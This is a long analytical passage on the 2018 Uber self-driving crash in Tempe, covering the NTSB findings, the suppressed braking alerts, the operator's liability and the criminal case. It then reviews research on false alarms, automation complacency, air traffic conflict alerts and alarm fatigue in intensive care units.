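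Uber also did little to check that its lone operators were watching the road. Cameras filmed them, but supervisors told the NTSB that they rarely looked at the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule. It fired nine and retrained the rest. Many more operators may have broken the rule, since Uber checked infrequently and usually after a report of a possible violation. Investigators found no sign that anybody had reviewed a recording of Vasquez before the crash.

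On the night of the crash, the operator was looking down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked there 23 times in the last three minutes or so. If a hazard had appeared at a random moment on that trip, there was about a one-in-three chance that she would have been looking down, and Uber's design depended on her noticing it without an alert.

### Probable cause and recommendations

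The NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the automated driving system because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. It said Uber contributed by assessing safety risks inadequately, overseeing operators ineffectively and lacking adequate measures against automation complacency (poor monitoring by people who have seen a system work well). It traced all three failings to Uber's poor safety culture. It also cited Herzberg's decision to cross away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing, as contributing factors.

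Neither the braking rule nor the one-second wait appears by name in that statement. Of the final report's 19 findings, one criticises the policy of not braking to make a crash less severe, and another criticises the loss of Volvo's systems, including its collision warning. No finding concerns the wait or Uber's decision not to alert the operator when the wait began.

The recommendations don't prescribe any design for alerts either. The NTSB asked for the following:

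- NHTSA should require developers to submit a safety self-assessment before testing on public roads, and should evaluate what they send. Submission was voluntary at the time, and only 16 companies had filed one, while 62 held testing permits in California alone.
- Arizona should make developers apply for permission to test, with a plan for inattentive operators and for preventing crashes or reducing their severity. A group of experts should review each application.
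- The association of state motor vehicle administrators should tell the other states about the crash and encourage them to do the same.
- Uber should finish setting up its safety management system, a formal process for finding and controlling risks across the company.

Under such a scheme, a developer could still use a silent wait but would have to explain to a regulator what would protect people during the wait if the operator was not looking.

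### Would another design have prevented the crash?

Volvo's simulation, in which the driver got a warning 2.5 seconds before impact, is the main evidence that an earlier warning was possible. Volvo's design also delayed braking, by 1.1 seconds, slightly longer than Uber's delay. But Volvo's system warned the driver at the start of the delay, and that delay began more than a second earlier than Uber's. Uber's car could in principle have given such a warning, since its radar had detected Herzberg at about twice the distance at which Volvo's simulated system did.

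The simulation has limits that matter for alerts. According to the NTSB, the simulated system recognised that Herzberg was on a collision path at 50 metres, a distance the car would cover in about 2.5 seconds. The warning therefore came almost as soon as the system recognised her, with hardly any time to confirm that the detection was real. Volvo assumed ideal sensors, which made confirmation unnecessary. The simulation also left out any response by the driver, so the 17 collisions avoided in 20 variations are evidence for automatic braking and do not show what the warning alone would have achieved.

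Track tests with real sensors, such as Thatcham's, support the case for Volvo's brakes. The NTSB also cited tests by Euro NCAP, the European car safety assessment programme, which used a Volvo S90 with the same generation of equipment. That car avoided a crossing adult at speeds up to 37 mph, but the Uber car was going faster.

All of these trials put a person or a dummy in front of the car. They measure how often the system misses a real hazard, but not how often it would brake or beep when there was none, which was Uber's stated worry. Volvo sold the system as standard equipment, so it must have considered the number of false alarms acceptable for ordinary customers. This suggests, though only indirectly, that a car in 2018 could have offered pedestrian warnings and braking without false alarms making it undriveable.

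In its own test, Uber fed the sensor data from the crash into its September 2018 software. It told the NTSB that the newer version correctly classified Herzberg as a pedestrian at about 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted that she would cross into the car's path, and started controlled braking more than four seconds before the impact.

The rerun is better evidence for the new tracking than for removing the wait. Four seconds before impact, the car was about 80 metres away, and stopping in that distance from 45 mph takes a deceleration of about 2.5 m/s². Uber's emergency threshold was 7 m/s², so braking this gently should not have triggered suppression even under the old rules. The new software kept an object's history when its label changed and could predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk. Uber's engineers also knew the crash in detail and had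 six months after it to improve the software, so success on the same data doesn't show how the software would handle another pedestrian on another road.

### What happened when Uber removed the wait

Uber justified the suppression period by citing the danger of false alarms. According to the NTSB, the company later shortened the period to less than a second while it checked the effects, and then removed it. By the time testing resumed in December 2018, the car braked immediately in an emergency, even if braking could only make the crash less severe. Uber reported no increase in hard braking in response to false alarms.

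If that result holds in general, the wait had become unnecessary within nine months of the crash. But the result comes from Uber, whose design was under investigation, and the NTSB's reports give no mileage and no count of false stops. Without those figures, "no increase" could be very weak evidence. For example, if removing the wait doubled the rate of false hard braking from one event per 1,000 miles to two, there would still be a 41% chance of seeing no more than one event in 1,000 miles of testing.

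The test conditions were also much easier. Uber was driving a one-mile loop near its Pittsburgh headquarters at up to 25 mph, compared with 45 mph in Tempe. Braking at 7 m/s², a car stops in about 9 metres from 25 mph and about 29 metres from 45 mph. A false detection 20 metres ahead would have required emergency braking in Tempe but only ordinary braking in Pittsburgh, so the wait had fewer false emergencies to filter out there.

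Uber had also changed other parts of the system, including how it combined sensor data and predicted movement. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber's statement covered the removal of suppression together with other technical and operational changes. The final report describes only what had happened since suppression ended, without noting that the statement also covered those other changes.

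Most plausibly, Uber's improved software needed the wait less, at least at low speed. This suggests that the wait was compensating for poor tracking, which Uber could have worked on directly. It does not show that Uber could have safely removed the wait in March 2018, when the car still discarded an object's history each time the label changed.

Templeton proposed a middle course in which Uber could have let the car brake by itself when its confidence in a hazard was high enough that false alarms would almost never occur. In less certain cases, the car could have given the operator an audible alert, perhaps with a short jab of the brakes. He conceded that the Tempe detection might not have qualified for automatic braking, because the software detected a bicycle suddenly appearing in the lane, which looks much like a false detection. The alert would still have sounded 1.2 seconds before impact,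 but Vasquez looked up at about that time anyway.

### Claims about ride comfort

Some commentary after the crash suggested that Uber had motives besides safety. On 4brad, Templeton described constant hard braking for "ghosts" as neither safe nor pleasant. He also repeated a claim that the company had cut the number of operators in a rush to prepare for a demonstration, but he labelled it as speculation and gave no source. He noted that the NTSB's preliminary report did not contain the claim leaked to The Information.

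Uber did not include comfort among the reasons it gave the NTSB for the wait. The company had stopped carrying passengers in its test cars in November 2017, so no customer was aboard on the night of the crash. Uber might still have been tuning the car for the comfort of future passengers, but the NTSB's reports contain no evidence that it introduced the wait for that purpose.

### The criminal case

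The Maricopa County Attorney's office would normally have handled the case, but it had worked with Uber before and sent the case to Yavapai County to avoid a conflict of interest. The Yavapai County Attorney returned the case in March 2019 and wrote in her letter that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" (Polk, 2019). Her office gave no further reasons (Jones Day, 2019), so it is not known whether or how much the braking design affected her decision.

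Polk recommended that the Tempe police investigate Vasquez further, according to Shepardson and Somerville (2019), in *Uber not criminally liable in fatal 2018 Arizona self-driving crash*. The police had already called the crash "entirely avoidable". But Polk said the collision video probably did not show the events accurately, according to Insurance Journal's *No Criminal Liability for Uber in Fatal 2018 Arizona Self-Driving Car Crash* (2019). This mattered to the case against Vasquez because Herzberg becomes visible in the footage only about two seconds before impact. If the road had been that dark, even an attentive driver would have had little time to react. NTSB investigators who visited the site at night could see considerably better than the video suggests.

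Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and Judge David Garbarino sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, as NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reported. The offence was an "undesignated" felony, which the court could reclassify as a misdemeanour if she completed her probation.

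Uber settled quickly with Herzberg's family, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article in the Arizona State Law Journal. Because of the settlement and the plea, neither case went to trial, where a court could have decided whether the silent wait was a reasonable design. The NTSB's findings do not answer the legal question either, because the agency does not assign fault and US law bars the use of its accident reports in lawsuits for damages.

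### Was the operator to blame?

The case against Vasquez is that she had a clear duty to watch the road and a simple way to prevent the death. Uber prohibited phone use while driving, and she could take control at any moment by touching the brake or the wheel. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

Vasquez disputed part of this account. She told investigators that she had been attending to the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's data show no interaction then. Green reports another version of her story, in which she was using the messaging app Slack for work. Phone records show that her streaming account played a television show continuously from 9:16 to 9:59 p.m., which covers the whole trip.

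There is also some doubt about how easily an attentive driver would have seen Herzberg. In a police test four nights later, an officer driving the Uber car could see a colleague standing in for her from 637 feet away, but the officer was driving at 5 mph and knew to look for someone. The NTSB estimated that a driver leaving the curve before the crash site might not have noticed her until 3.9 seconds before impact, when the car was 243 feet away.

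Green does not think any of this makes Vasquez the main cause. He points out that the NTSB itself described people as very poor at monitoring reliable automation and called her distraction a typical effect of complacency. If the lapse was predictable, he argues, the responsibility lies with those who had the time and knowledge to prevent it, and Uber had years and large resources while Vasquez had a few seconds. He also criticizes the NTSB for leaving the software's failures, including the late alert, out of its list of contributing causes.

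He says this is because investigators use "probable cause" as a technical term for the last event that could have changed the outcome, usually something the driver did. He compares it with NHTSA's much-quoted figure that human error was involved in 94% of crashes. That figure counts crashes that the driver had the last chance to prevent, and NHTSA warned against reading it as assigning fault.

Green partly blames Uber, but he considers Herzberg's own behaviour probably the major cause, because she could have waited for the car to pass. He also gets some details wrong. He writes that the system identified a pedestrian 1.2 seconds before impact, when it had labelled her a bicycle. And he attributes to the NTSB's report an exclamation about complacency that comes from a separate statement by its vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg.

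In his statement, Landsberg spread the blame more widely than in the official probable cause. He held Vasquez responsible for breaking a phone rule she knew about, but also accused Uber's managers of complacency for removing the second person from the car when testing seemed to be going well.

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which a person with limited control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails, much as a car's crumple zone takes the force of a collision. The term partly fits the Tempe crash, because Uber chose to have the system wait without alerting the operator and to put only one operator in the car, yet only Vasquez faced charges. It fits less well in that she could take full control of the car at any time, although she had no prompt to do so.

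Part of the disagreement is about what kind of system this was. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* classifies the car as Level 3, in which the person may stop watching until the car requests a takeover, and questions whether anybody could respond instantly. Green uses the same classification to argue that the car should have given Vasquez a timely takeover request. The NTSB, however, described the system as intended for Level 4, with a human monitor during testing. Under that arrangement, the relevant time was the two to four seconds in which Vasquez could have seen Herzberg for herself.

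Templeton thought it acceptable in principle to leave emergency braking to a human, since ordinary cars do the same and every developer relies on operators to handle what its prototype can't yet do. He thought Uber's mistake was supervising those operators badly. A commenter on his article replied that supervising an immature system is much harder than ordinary driving, and that a car which can't be trusted to brake in an emergency should not be driving itself on public roads. The commenter added that Uber could have checked for false detections while a person drove and the software ran in the background. Templeton answered that developers learn less that way, and that the risk to the public is no greater with good supervision.

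Uber supervised its drivers more closely when it resumed testing. It put two people in each car again and installed a camera system that sounded a chime if the person in the driver's seat looked away from the road for several seconds. The system also sent a report to a supervisor, who reviewed the video. Vasquez had looked down seven times, for at least three seconds each time, in the three minutes before the crash, so the chime might well have sounded before Herzberg was in danger.

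## Experiments on how people respond to false alarms

Since at least the 1980s, psychologists have run experiments, mostly with students in laboratories, to test whether people stop heeding a system that is often wrong. False alarms generally made people respond later or less often, but the size of the effect varied widely. A study of air traffic controllers at work found no sign of it.

### The cry-wolf effect

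In *Cry Wolf* (1984), the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz described experiments on the cry-wolf effect, which he called the false alarm effect. In the basic experiment, he threatened volunteers with an electric shock, canceled it, and then threatened them again. The second threat generally frightened them less.

Heart rate was a standard measure of fear in this work. In an earlier experiment, Hess and Breznitz made 96 people wait six minutes for a shock they could not avoid. Half of them also did a stressful task that ended 30 seconds before the shock was due, and their heart rates then indicated less fear than those of the others. The experiment included no false alarms, but it shows how researchers could use heart rate to measure how seriously people took a threat without asking them. The method is limited because a person can be less frightened by an alarm and still look up when it sounds.

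Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, had 138 students work on a demanding computer task while alarms went off, each a coloured light paired with a sound from an aircraft cockpit. Either 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. About 90% of the students responded at roughly the rate at which alarms were true, which is known as probability matching. The other 10% or so responded to nearly all the alarms or nearly none.

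Matching the response rate to the share of true alarms is a poor strategy for someone who cannot tell true alarms from false ones. If a share p of the alarms is true and the person responds to the same share at random, they are right in p² + (1 − p)² of cases. When 75% of alarms are true, they are right 62.5% of the time, but they would be right 75% of the time if they responded to every alarm.

Matching does much more harm when a miss is much worse than a needless response. Suppose that 25 of 100 alarms are true, and that the penalty is 1 point for a needless response and 10 for ignoring a true alarm. Responding to every alarm incurs 75 points, and ignoring every alarm incurs 250. A matcher, who responds to about 25% of alarms, makes about 19 needless responses and ignores about 19 true alarms. The total is about 206 points, closer to the result of ignoring every alarm than to that of responding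 to every one.

People may be able to unlearn probability matching. *Probability matching in choice under uncertainty* (2016) describes people who kept matching their choices to the odds when money was at stake, even when there was no pattern to find. Once the researchers described the strategy of always choosing the likelier option, many of them rated it as better. But drivers responding to an alarm don't have the time to think that people have when choosing between bets.

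*The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon* (Bliss, 1993), the dissertation behind the 1995 paper, found that the urgency of the alarm and the difficulty of the main task also changed how often students responded, but only modestly. Louder sounds and redder lights are therefore unlikely to make up for a history of false alarms. In a laboratory study, *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* (Getty, Swets and colleagues, 1995) found that people also responded more slowly when a smaller share of the warnings was true.

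People ignore far fewer alarms when they can check each one against other information, although checking takes attention from their other tasks. Drivers can often check a collision warning with one glance through the windscreen. If they look up, they have less reason than Bliss's students to answer alarms at random.

### Do false alarms also spoil the silence?

The distinction between compliance (acting on an alert) and reliance (relaxing while there is none) comes from the psychologist Joachim Meyer, who argued that an alarm system gives people two separate kinds of information. The usefulness of an alert depends on how many of the system's alerts are true, and the usefulness of its silence depends on how often silence means safety.

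On this reasoning, false alarms should lower compliance without affecting reliance, and misses should do the reverse. For example, someone whose smoke detector goes off whenever they make toast has good reason to doubt the alarm, but no reason to start checking for fires when it is quiet.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested whether people behave this way. They gave 32 students two equally important tasks. One was to keep a drifting target in place with a joystick. The other was to watch a gauge, work out its reading, and press a key if the reading left a permitted range, such as 5,500 plus or minus 800. The gauge failed in half of the 30-second trials. One group had no help, and the other three had an aid that announced failures in a synthetic voice.

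The students knew whether their aid was perfect and, if it was not, which kind of mistake it made. After 20 practice trials they did 80 that counted:

| | No aid | Perfect aid | Aid with false alarms | Aid with misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Failures announced, out of 40 | – | 40 | 40 | 8 |
| False alarms in 40 harmless trials | – | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| Joystick error | 131 | 98 | 243 | 182 |
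| Accuracy on the gauge (d′) | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
| Response time, all failures | 0.82 s | 0.42 s | 1.91 s | 0.88 s |
| Response time after a true alarm | – | 0.41 s | 1.69 s | 0.37 s |

The measure d′ comes from signal detection theory and is higher when people are better at telling failures from harmless trials. (The paper's text gives the joystick errors of 131 and 98 the other way round, but also says that the perfect aid improved tracking, so the two numbers appear to be swapped there.)

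Students whose aid gave false alarms still reported a failure after 93% of its true alarms, but they took 1.3 seconds longer than students with the perfect aid, apparently because they checked the gauge first. At 45 mph a car travels about 26 metres in that time. But the researchers had deliberately made the gauge hard to read, so a driver who only has to look at the road would probably need less time.

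Meyer's separation held only for misses, which had no measurable effect on how fast students answered a true alarm. False alarms harmed both compliance and reliance. The aid that gave false alarms never missed a failure, so students could have ignored the gauge until the voice alert sounded. But their joystick work suffered even before any alert, and also in trials with no failure and no alarm.

The researchers offered several explanations. The frequent voice may have been disruptive in itself. False alarms are also more noticeable than misses, so students may have judged the aid to be generally bad without distinguishing between the two kinds of error. Or they may have looked at the gauge early to be ready for the next alarm, but this fits poorly with how long they then took to decide.

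Eye movements give some support to the idea that false alarms draw attention away from other work. Wickens, Dixon and colleagues tracked the gaze of people flying a simulated drone with a similar choice of aids in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*. According to Dixon and colleagues, frequent false alarms made people look more at the gauges and less at their other tasks, but the experiment was too small to settle the question.

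The 2006 experiment was also small, with about eight students in each group. The researchers concluded that false alarms do more harm overall than misses. The difference was clear on the gauge task, but the two imperfect aids showed no statistically significant difference in joystick error. Other experiments have found that misses also slightly reduce compliance.

The students performed worse because they kept checking a gauge that they could have left to the aid, but the same habit could be useful in a car, where a supervising driver is supposed to keep checking. If a few false alarms made drivers less willing to trust the system when it was silent, they might shift some of their attention from a phone to the road. A joystick task can't show whether they would.

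### How often must an aid be right?

Wickens and Dixon (2007) combined the results of 20 studies of imperfect diagnostic aids and plotted how much each aid helped against how reliable it was. They found that people did worse with an aid than without one when its reliability was below about 70%. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect* puts the threshold nearer 75%, citing the same synthesis. The student results described above fit this pattern, since both imperfect aids were right in 60% of trials and both groups using them did worse on average than the group without an aid.

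This figure is easy to misapply to cars. "Reliability" here means the share of all the aid's judgments that are correct, including when it correctly gives no alert. That measure is reasonable when something goes wrong in half of the trials, but hazards are rare on the road, so almost any system scores high. The detector in the base-rate example was right in 99% of situations, even though it gave about 100 false alerts for each true one. A broken detector that never gave an alert would be right in 99.99% of them.

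A designer also can't apply the 70% figure to the share of alerts that are true, because that is a different quantity. A collision warning might still be well worth having if only 30% of its alerts are true.

Designers also can't choose between aids on reliability alone, because equally reliable aids can affect performance very differently. On the gauge task, two aids were each 60% reliable. Students whose aid missed failures did about as well as students with no aid, but those whose aid gave false alarms were much less accurate and took more than twice as long.

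How much a warning helps also depends on how well the person would do without it. A driver who is reading a message has much more to gain from a mediocre warning than an attentive driver on an empty road, who may gain nothing.

### False alarms that drivers can explain

Lees and Lee tested warnings in a driving simulator with 64 people aged 20 to 35. Each drove for about 27 minutes at 35 mph through an urban area with 17 staged traffic events. Twelve of these events looked potentially dangerous but came to nothing, such as a car straightening up in a parking space. The other five required the driver to brake or steer. The researchers divided the drivers into four groups of 16:

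- One group had no warning system.
- One had an accurate system that warned only of the five real dangers.
- One had the same five warnings plus 12 unnecessary ones, each timed to a harmless event that the driver could see.
- One had the five warnings plus 12 false ones, which sounded 100 metres before or after the harmless events and so seemed random.

In both flawed systems, 5 of 17 alarms (29%) were true. If the share of true alarms determined how people respond, the two groups should have responded alike.

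Drivers braked after 82% of the unnecessary alarms, which came during harmless events, but after only 35% of the false ones. Part of that gap is unsurprising, because the harmless events gave drivers something to brake for. But drivers who got an alarm during these events also braked more often than drivers who met the same events without one.

The more telling comparison is what happened at the four real dangers that developed gradually. Drivers who had experienced unnecessary alarms braked most often of all. Those who had experienced false alarms slowed down less than drivers with the accurate system and tended to swerve instead, much like drivers with no warnings. On a five-point scale of trust, the system with unnecessary alarms scored 3.8, the accurate system 3.3 and the system with false alarms 2.5. (The first two scores were too close to count as different.)

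The fifth danger was a parked car that pulled out suddenly. The type of warning system made no measurable difference to how drivers responded to it. Either the car pulled out too quickly for the warning to help, or the experiment was too small to detect a difference.

Lees and Lee explain the results by what drivers could learn from each alarm. An unnecessary alarm is useless at that moment, but the driver can see what triggered it and learn how the system works, whereas the driver learns nothing from a random false alarm. They conclude that designers should put more effort into removing false alarms than unnecessary ones.

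The distinction between unnecessary and random alarms matters for the alert about unidentified objects that might have helped in Tempe. The operator could often have seen what triggered the alert, such as a pedestrian on the median, so it resembles the simulator's unnecessary alarms more than its random ones. This weakens the objection that operators would have stopped listening, but doesn't remove it. Lees and Lee's drivers heard 12 needless alarms in one session, while an operator might have heard hundreds, and Lees and Lee expected unnecessary alarms to become annoying with time.

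Half of the drivers in each group also did a word-matching task on a touchscreen and earned ten cents for each correct answer. Among these distracted drivers, those with any of the three warning systems, including the one with random false alarms, lifted off the accelerator sooner than those with no system. However, drivers with the random false alarms then braked as weakly as those with no system. Their faster first reaction is still evidence, from the drivers who most needed help, against the claim that a system with many false alarms is no better than a silent one.

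The evidence is not strong, because each combination of system and distraction had only eight drivers, and Lees and Lee say their design could detect only large effects. The false alarms also always came at a fixed distance from an event, so they were not quite random, and drivers may have found some meaning in them.

Missed warnings can also reduce trust. Lees and Lee cite research by Madhavan and colleagues in which people lost trust in an aid when it missed a target they could easily see, even when it was better than they were at finding difficult targets. Designers who suppress alerts to preserve drivers' trust may therefore lose some of it if the car gives no warning about a pedestrian in plain view.

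### Air traffic controllers

Students who hear fake alarms for an hour have little at stake, but air traffic controllers work with imperfect alerts for years, and lives depend on how they respond. The controllers' main alert warns that two aircraft are on course to pass too close.

Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, looked for a cry-wolf effect in the radar records of 497 conflict alerts at five control facilities. They classified each alert as true or false, and checked whether an aircraft then changed course, how soon it did so, and whether the two aircraft ended up too close. They classified 47% of the alerts as false. At facilities with more false alerts, controllers did not ignore true alerts or respond late to them more often, and aircraft did not pass too close together more often. Controllers had often acted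 before the alert came.

That last finding probably explains the others. A controller who is already watching both aircraft and has told one of them to turn does not need the alert, so distrusting it does little harm. The same would be true of drivers who watch the road as closely. The result is much weaker evidence about drivers who look up only when alerted.

The study covered only five facilities, so it could have missed a moderate tendency for one rate to rise with the other. The radar tracks show when an aircraft turned, but not whether a controller glanced at an alert and dismissed it.

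The share of needless alerts is higher in other counts. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of conflict alerts at en-route facilities were nuisances, as were 91% of warnings that an aircraft was too low. They based these estimates partly on how many alerts controllers responded to. This method cannot reveal a cry-wolf effect, because it could count a true alert that a controller ignored as a nuisance.

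*The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) reports the most extreme figures. Over 11 months, a control system for the upper airspace of part of West Africa produced 315 short-term conflict alerts, and expert reviewers judged 313 of them false. The other two were too few to measure whether controllers had become slower to respond to true alerts.

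*The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* also raises the possibility that controllers will come to disregard other alarms that sound the same as a frequently false alert. This is a reason to give uncertain hazard alerts in a car a different sound from the one that means "brake now".

### When a quiet system works too well

Reliable automation creates the opposite problem, automation complacency, which Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh demonstrated in 1993. Volunteers did a tracking task and managed a fuel supply by hand while an automated system monitored engine gauges and occasionally failed. When the system's reliability stayed constant, people became much worse at catching its failures after about 20 minutes. They did far better when its reliability kept changing. When monitoring the gauges was their only task, they caught failures very efficiently whether its reliability varied or not.

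In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the later research and concluded that complacency appears when other tasks compete for a person's attention. They found it in experts as well as beginners, and simple practice did not eliminate it. Telling supervising drivers to pay attention is therefore a weak safeguard, particularly if they have a tablet to operate or a phone within reach.

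Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, distinguish between two errors that an aid can make after working reliably for a long time. The aid can give wrong advice, which people may follow, or it can fail to give advice when it should, which people may not notice. Suppressing an alert about a real hazard is the second kind of error.

The driving simulator results hint at the same problem. Among drivers without the touchscreen task, those with the accurate warning system lifted off the accelerator later than those with no system. Lees and Lee suspect that they had begun to wait for the alarm. However, drivers with a warning system spent no more time on the touchscreen than drivers without one, so the warnings did not increase distraction during a half-hour drive. The researchers never made the system miss a danger, which would have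 directly tested whether drivers had come to depend on it.

Complacency also limits how far the gauge experiment supports withholding doubtful alerts. Students whose aid missed failures caught 95% of the ones it missed. But that aid missed 32 of 40 failures and the students knew to expect it, so they kept watching. A driver whose car withholds doubtful alerts may go for months without seeing a miss, because hazards are rare and misses are rarer still.

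The laboratory finding that false alarms are worse than misses therefore applies to systems that often make both kinds of error. It does not show that a driver will cope with a rare miss after months without an alert.

### Fitting the threshold to the person

Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, analysed a person and an alarm as one system. They considered flight decks, power plants and automated factories, where an automated monitor alerts a human operator when its preprogrammed rules indicate a problem, and the operator then decides whether there is one. The best alarm threshold for the pair therefore depends on the operator's workload and habits as well as on the detector.

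The detector from the base-rate example can illustrate this. In a million situations with 100 real hazards, its threshold determines how many hazards produce an alert. The number that get a response depends on the driver. The table compares a driver who responds to every alert with one who follows the probability-matching rule:

| False-alarm rate | Share of alerts that are true | Hazards answered by a driver who always responds | Hazards answered by a driver who matches |
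| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 1% | 99 | 1 |
| 0.1% | 9% | 94 | 8 |
| 0.01% | 45% | 82 | 37 |
| 0.001% | 87% | 65 | 56 |

With the same sensor and road, the loosest threshold catches the most hazards for the driver who always responds, while the strictest threshold in the table is best for the matcher by a wide margin. A threshold ten times stricter than that would be worse for the matcher, catching 45 hazards.

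The matching column is the most favorable to suppression, and real drivers probably fall somewhere between the columns. The figures of 1% and 9% are extrapolations, because Bliss and colleagues tested no alarms that were true less than 25% of the time. The students with the gauge also did not match their response rate to their aid's reliability. They responded slowly but answered 93% of true alarms, although only 56% of the aid's alarms were true.

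An alarm with only two states also throws information away. The software may have overwhelming evidence for one alert and very little for another, but both sound the same to the driver. A graded or "likelihood" alarm uses different signals for different strengths of evidence. Sorting the alerts of the same detector by the strength of the evidence behind them gives these groups:

| Strength of evidence | Alerts | Real hazards among them | Share true |
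| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Very strong | 75 | 65 | 87% |
| Strong | 107 | 17 | 16% |
| Moderate | 912 | 12 | 1.3% |
| Weak | 9,004 | 5 | 0.05% |

Suppose the car uses a loud sound for the top group, a softer one for the next, and stays silent for the rest. It gives 182 alerts, as many as a single alarm at the 0.01% setting, and covers the same 82 hazards. The matching driver responds to 37 of them with the single alarm and 59 with the two sounds, because the loud alert is right often enough to be worth responding to and false alarms from the softer one no longer reduce the driver's trust in it.

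In 1988, Sorkin and two colleagues tested likelihood alarms, which used colours or synthetic speech to indicate how likely a signal was, on people who were tracking a target while judging a set of numbers. The participants used the extra information in their decisions, and it did not necessarily add to their mental load. The alarm was based on a sensible estimate of likelihood, though, and grading an alarm cannot improve a bad estimate. Uber's software did not predict a collision in Tempe until 1.2 seconds before impact, so an alarm graded by the predicted risk of collision would have been silent until then. To warn the operator sooner, the grading would also have had to account for the software's uncertainty about what it was tracking.

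## Hospital monitors and two transport crashes: alarms ignored and alarms switched off

Hospitals have measured alarm fatigue, the dulled response of people who hear many alarms that need no action, in the most detail. Two transport crashes show opposite extremes. An agency had switched off a troublesome warning before the 1997 crash on Guam, and another agency had let a warning go off thousands of times a week before the 2009 crash in Washington.

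### Alarms in intensive care

Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every alarm from the bedside monitors in five adult intensive care units in San Francisco during March 2013. The monitors of 461 patients produced 2,558,760 alarms. Most appeared only as text on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound. The audible alarms averaged 187 a day for each occupied bed, or about one every eight minutes.

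Four nurses with research training then checked 12,671 heart-rhythm alarms against the patients' electrocardiograms (ECGs, recordings of the heart's electrical activity) and other readings. They judged 88.8% of the alarms false. Pairs of nurses who rated the same 300 alarms agreed on 95% of them.

| Alarm | Number | Share false |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No heartbeat | 792 | 67% |
| Ventricular fibrillation (the heart quivers and stops pumping) | 158 | 32% |
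| Ventricular tachycardia (a dangerous fast rhythm) | 3,861 | 87% |
| Accelerated ventricular rhythm (usually harmless) | 4,361 | 95% |
| Pause of three seconds | 2,239 | 88% |
| Ventricular bradycardia (a slow rhythm) | 1,260 | 97% |

The monitors used the same continual beeping for the first three alarms in the table. Together, those alarms were true 18% of the time, but the fibrillation alarm alone was true 68% of the time. Nurses could not tell it from the other two by sound, and there were 24 tachycardia alarms for every fibrillation alarm. A separate sound for fibrillation would have worked like the graded alarms that psychologists have tried in the laboratory, because nurses would have had good reason to trust it.

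One patient produced 45% of the alarms that the nurses checked. Even if all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80% of the other patients' alarms were false too, so the high rate of false alarms does not depend on one unusual case.

That patient's false alarms occurred because the heartbeat signal was weak in six of the seven ECG channels, which led the software to undercount the beats. The signal in the seventh channel was strong enough that software using all the channels could have avoided the problem. Movement caused other false alarms. In one recording, something like toothbrushing produced a pattern in six channels that looked like a dangerous rhythm, while the remaining channel showed a normal heartbeat. Better use of the sensors already attached to the patient would remove such alarms without delaying true ones.

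Many true alarms were also useless. Treatment guidelines do not call for drugs when a patient has an accelerated ventricular rhythm. The manufacturer had set that alarm to appear only as text, but the hospital had changed it to beep. Turning the sound off again would have silenced a third of the alarms the nurses checked, and none of those alarms accompanied a resuscitation call.

Tachycardia generally needs treatment in hospital only if it lasts at least 30 seconds. Excluding one patient whose implanted device ended each episode, monitors gave 168 true tachycardia alarms, only 12 of which were for episodes that long. All 12 episodes were life-threatening, and they occurred in six patients, five of whom died. Including false alarms, nurses heard roughly 300 tachycardia alarms for each episode that needed treatment. The base-rate problem therefore occurs even in hospitals, where the danger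 is much more common than on the road.

Staff could have prevented some of the alarms by adjusting the monitors. One patient with a long-standing irregular heartbeat had an average heart rate of 130 to 135, just above the alarm limit of 130. Nobody raised the limit or silenced the repeated alarm for the irregular rhythm, and the monitor produced 211 alarms an hour for six days.

The researchers checked only alarms that had gone off, so they couldn't tell how many dangerous rhythms the monitors missed. A designer would need that number before making the alarms stricter.

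### Do nurses respond more slowly?

In 2010, a patient died in a well-known US hospital after several low-heart-rate alarms that no one on the unit remembered hearing. According to Drew and colleagues, federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death. A single case cannot show how often alarm fatigue contributes to deaths.

The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, cited more than 560 alarm-related deaths over four years in a Food and Drug Administration database (*Joint Commission Alert Medical Device Alarm Safety in Hospitals*, 2013). The commission's own database contained 98 alarm-related events from January 2009 to June 2012. Of these, 80 were deaths and 13 caused permanent loss of function, according to ECRI (2013), a nonprofit that studies medical technology. Hospitals are known to under-report such events.

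"Alarm-related" covers more than alarm fatigue. A patient may die because nurses have stopped noticing an alarm or because someone has turned it off, and the totals do not separate the two. Drew and colleagues mention official warnings about deaths after staff silenced monitors. Some staff had presumably turned alarms off because so many were false, in which case alarm fatigue and suppression both contributed to the deaths.

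The commission also estimated that 85% to 99% of alarms need no clinical intervention, as ECRI's *Joint Commission Releases Sentinel Event Alert on Alarm Hazards* (2013) reported. This estimate includes true alarms that need no action, so it isn't a false-alarm rate.

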